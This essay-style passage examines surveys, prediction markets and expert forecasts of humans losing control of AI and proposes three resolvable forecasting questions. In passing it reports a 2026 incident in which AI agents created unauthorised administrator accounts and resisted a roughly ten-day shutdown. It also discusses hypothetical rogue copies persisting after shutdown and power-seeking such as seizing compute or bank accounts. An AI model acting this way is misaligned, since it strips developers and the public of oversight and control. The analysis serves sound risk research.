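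Estimates differ even when everyone answers the same question. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, that asked the panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. It also asked about smaller AI accidents, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

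These questions are much easier to resolve than the ones from 2023, but none of them measures control. An AI system could kill a tenth of humanity while following a terrorist's orders. A government that restricts a model is exercising control over AI, so an early date for that event might be good news. Democratic backsliding, which the panel also forecast, is a loss of influence over society, but it can happen without AI.

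In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for a study at MIT (Noetel, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The five risks with the highest expected severity for 2025 to 2030 were dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false or misleading information (Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*).

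The list of 24 risks splits "loss of control" into separate entries for AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's, AI that has dangerous capabilities, and people's loss of agency and autonomy. This is sensible because the entries correspond to different things people could lose, but it means the study can't provide a single figure for loss of control.

The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify but score only 75 on Stix and colleagues' damage scale.

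The 18 risk categories overlap, so an attack on a power grid by a misaligned agent could count under at least three of them. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), which the experts probably did not believe. The separate figures may be useful for ranking the risks, but their sum is not a valid estimate of the overall risk.

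The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts, whose main concerns included regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. Regulatory capture would be a loss of control to other people rather than to AI.

In October 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults blunter questions in a survey for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Here at least, it makes sense that the figure for losing control is higher, because people could lose control and survive. But the 63% is the share of people who chose the word "likely", not a probability, and the question had no deadline.

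In a 2024 Ipsos poll, an average of 60% of people across many countries called an AI-based defence system "breaking free of human control" a very real or somewhat real threat, according to Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025*. This doesn't show how likely they thought it was, because someone who puts the chance at 1% could give the same answer as someone who puts it at 90%.

More recent polls cover what should be done about AI. According to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported in November favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Forecasters can't derive a probability of losing control from either result, because a researcher might want to slow down because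 of a 2% chance of disaster, or because of unemployment.

### Markets on loss of control

Forecasting platforms have to specify what would settle a question, because someone eventually has to declare the result. On Manifold, where people bet play money, one market for 2026 resolves "yes" if "an AI system loses control and directly causes over $100 million in damages". The wording is odd, since it is people who lose control of the system. Read literally, it could include a trading program that malfunctions. Whether the Hugging Face attack counts could depend on whether OpenAI's paused training is damage that the agents "directly" caused. An incident can be costly without being persistent, though one user found it hard to imagine one this costly in which the AI system couldn't also install itself permanently on some unsecured servers.

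Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* takes its wording from a study in which experts had found the question especially informative. It resolves "yes" if the developers of an AI system that cost at least $5 million to develop try to disable or destroy it after it has sought power, for example by taking a large amount of computing power without permission or taking over a bank account. OpenAI deactivated its research model after the Hugging Face attack, which arguably already meets the conditions for a "yes". But a "yes" is better evidence of misalignment than of lost control, because developers who switch off a misbehaving system have shown that they can still control it.

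Manifold's question *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* is about when a rogue AI will cause a million deaths. It excludes incidents in which the operators knew of the risk and ignored it. This rule presumably excludes ordinary recklessness, but it could also exclude the disaster that AI companies have warned about, because their warnings would prove that they knew of the risk.

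Far more people forecast AI capability than loss of control. In July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus, another platform, expected the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. They expected the first fully general one in November 2030. These dates aren't forecasts of losing control, though they are often quoted in arguments about it. People could keep control of a general AI system for decades, and they could also lose control of a narrower one before any general system exists.

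### Expectations about automated AI research

Many forecasts of losing control begin with a forecast that AI will take over AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) described a change of mind on 13 November, due in large part to AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Patel also expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

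Two weeks later, Patel hosted the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-writer of *AI 2027*. According to the podcast's summary, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo a chance above 50%, of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in the year after the debate. They agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% was not huge, and that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

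Their other main disagreement, which has little to do with dates, was about how well AI systems that far outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and whether the fairly nice behaviour of current systems is much evidence about this. Suppose one person gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance and thinks people would lose control in half of such cases. Another gives it a 50% chance but thinks people would lose control in a fifth of them. Both put the chance of losing control this way at 10%, so a survey that published only that figure would not show that they disagree.

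Christiano's recent statements similarly separate ability from outcome. In November, he gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. This forecast concerns what AI could do, and the chance that AI would actually overthrow the government must be lower. In September, he had addressed control directly, seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted by Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. That statement fits the narrow definitions well but gives no probability or date.

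Conditional questions can let forecasters estimate each step separately. In a pilot described by METR (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute and METR asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. One question was whether the rate of AI progress would more than triple. Eighteen people are too few for a reliable median, but the format would suit questions about losing control well. For instance, forecasters could estimate how likely agents are to do 90% of a company's research, and separately how likely a lasting rogue deployment would be if they did.

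#### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison noted that the letter had 1,324 signatures by early August.

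Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories of the open letter include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Dean Ball also signed, although he rejects the view that AI will inevitably sideline people. His signature is consistent with that position, since a person can doubt that something will happen and still want safeguards against it.

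For the same reason, the letter is not a forecast. It gives no probability, and its signatories were self-selected, so their number doesn't show what employees who declined or never saw it believe. Some signatories went much further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

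The letter is better evidence about the present. In it, over a thousand people who build AI asked for a working way to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. That request makes sense only if the tools for doing so do not yet exist or do not work well enough. Any one company can pause its own training, as OpenAI did in July, but its competitors then carry on.

### Being wrong about capability

Some forecasts of AI capability are now old enough to check. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

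| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
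| Todd: annualised revenue of frontier AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Possibly too high |
| Most forecasters: effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Epoch AI analysed a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close. Todd's own forecasts improved after Todd accepted, by the end of 2025, that the faster trend since 2024 would continue. But other forecasts were far off. In one wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

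Experts' underestimates of AI capability affect their forecasts of losing control, but do not by themselves show that those forecasts were too low. Suppose that in 2024 an expert gave dangerous AI agents a 20% chance of existing by 2028, and thought there was a 10% chance that people would lose control of them if they did exist. The expert's overall estimate was 2%. If the expert now raises the first figure to 80% and keeps the second at 10%, the overall estimate rises to 8%. But the second figure may change too. If faster progress leaves too little time to prepare, it might be 25%, for a total of 20%. It might instead fall to 2% if accidents have frightened companies into much better monitoring and capable AI helps with it. The total would then be 1.6%, below the original 2%.

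A warning about losing control can also prevent the event it predicts, because the people who read it can act on it, whereas expecting AI to pass FrontierMath doesn't make the test harder. OpenAI has already shown that it will respond to an incident, extending its monitoring after the July attack. The forecasters who were badly wrong about mathematics were right that most of the economy would carry on as before (last row of the table), which is relevant because control depends on organisations at least as much as on models.

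The biggest obstacle to judging experts' forecasts of losing control is that experts have no comparable record on control. No one can say whether they tend to be too worried or too calm until some of these forecasts can be checked against what happened.

### Three questions that could be settled

Such a record could start with one question for each level of control. The questions below allow time for reports to appear, because the facts of an incident often come out months later.

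Forecasters could answer this question about a single AI system: *Will a developer or government report by the end of 2028 that copies of an AI system were still running, without anyone's permission, 30 days after the developer first tried to stop them in 2027?* The July attack would not have counted, since OpenAI's shutdown took about ten days. The words "without anyone's permission" exclude copies that people download or steal and then run on purpose. Copies could run for 30 days without being reported if nobody found them. A company might also keep quiet, because California's law would generally not require a report unless somebody was hurt.

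A forecasting question about companies could be *Will Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI report by the end of 2028 that AI agents held administrator access to its own systems for seven days in a row in 2027, without any employee having granted it?* Companies sometimes publish such facts, as OpenAI did when it described the 22 administrator accounts that models had created. But the question favours companies that monitor their systems poorly, because one with excellent monitoring could find and report a forgotten account, resolving the question "yes", while a careless competitor found nothing. The question also misses passive loss of control, in which employees might have approved every permission.

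For society, one possible question is *Will a court or national audit office in a G7 country find by the end of 2032 that a public body was still relying on an AI system two years after a court, minister or legislature had ordered it to stop?* This tests whether people can take back a decision they have delegated, using judgments and audit reports that are usually public. The answer can only be "yes" if somebody gives the order, so the question would miss a country so dependent on AI that no minister dared to try. Governments also struggle to replace ordinary software, so a forecaster should count how often they miss the same deadline with systems that contain no AI. If replacing an old payroll program takes just as long, the delay is probably not evidence of losing control to AI.
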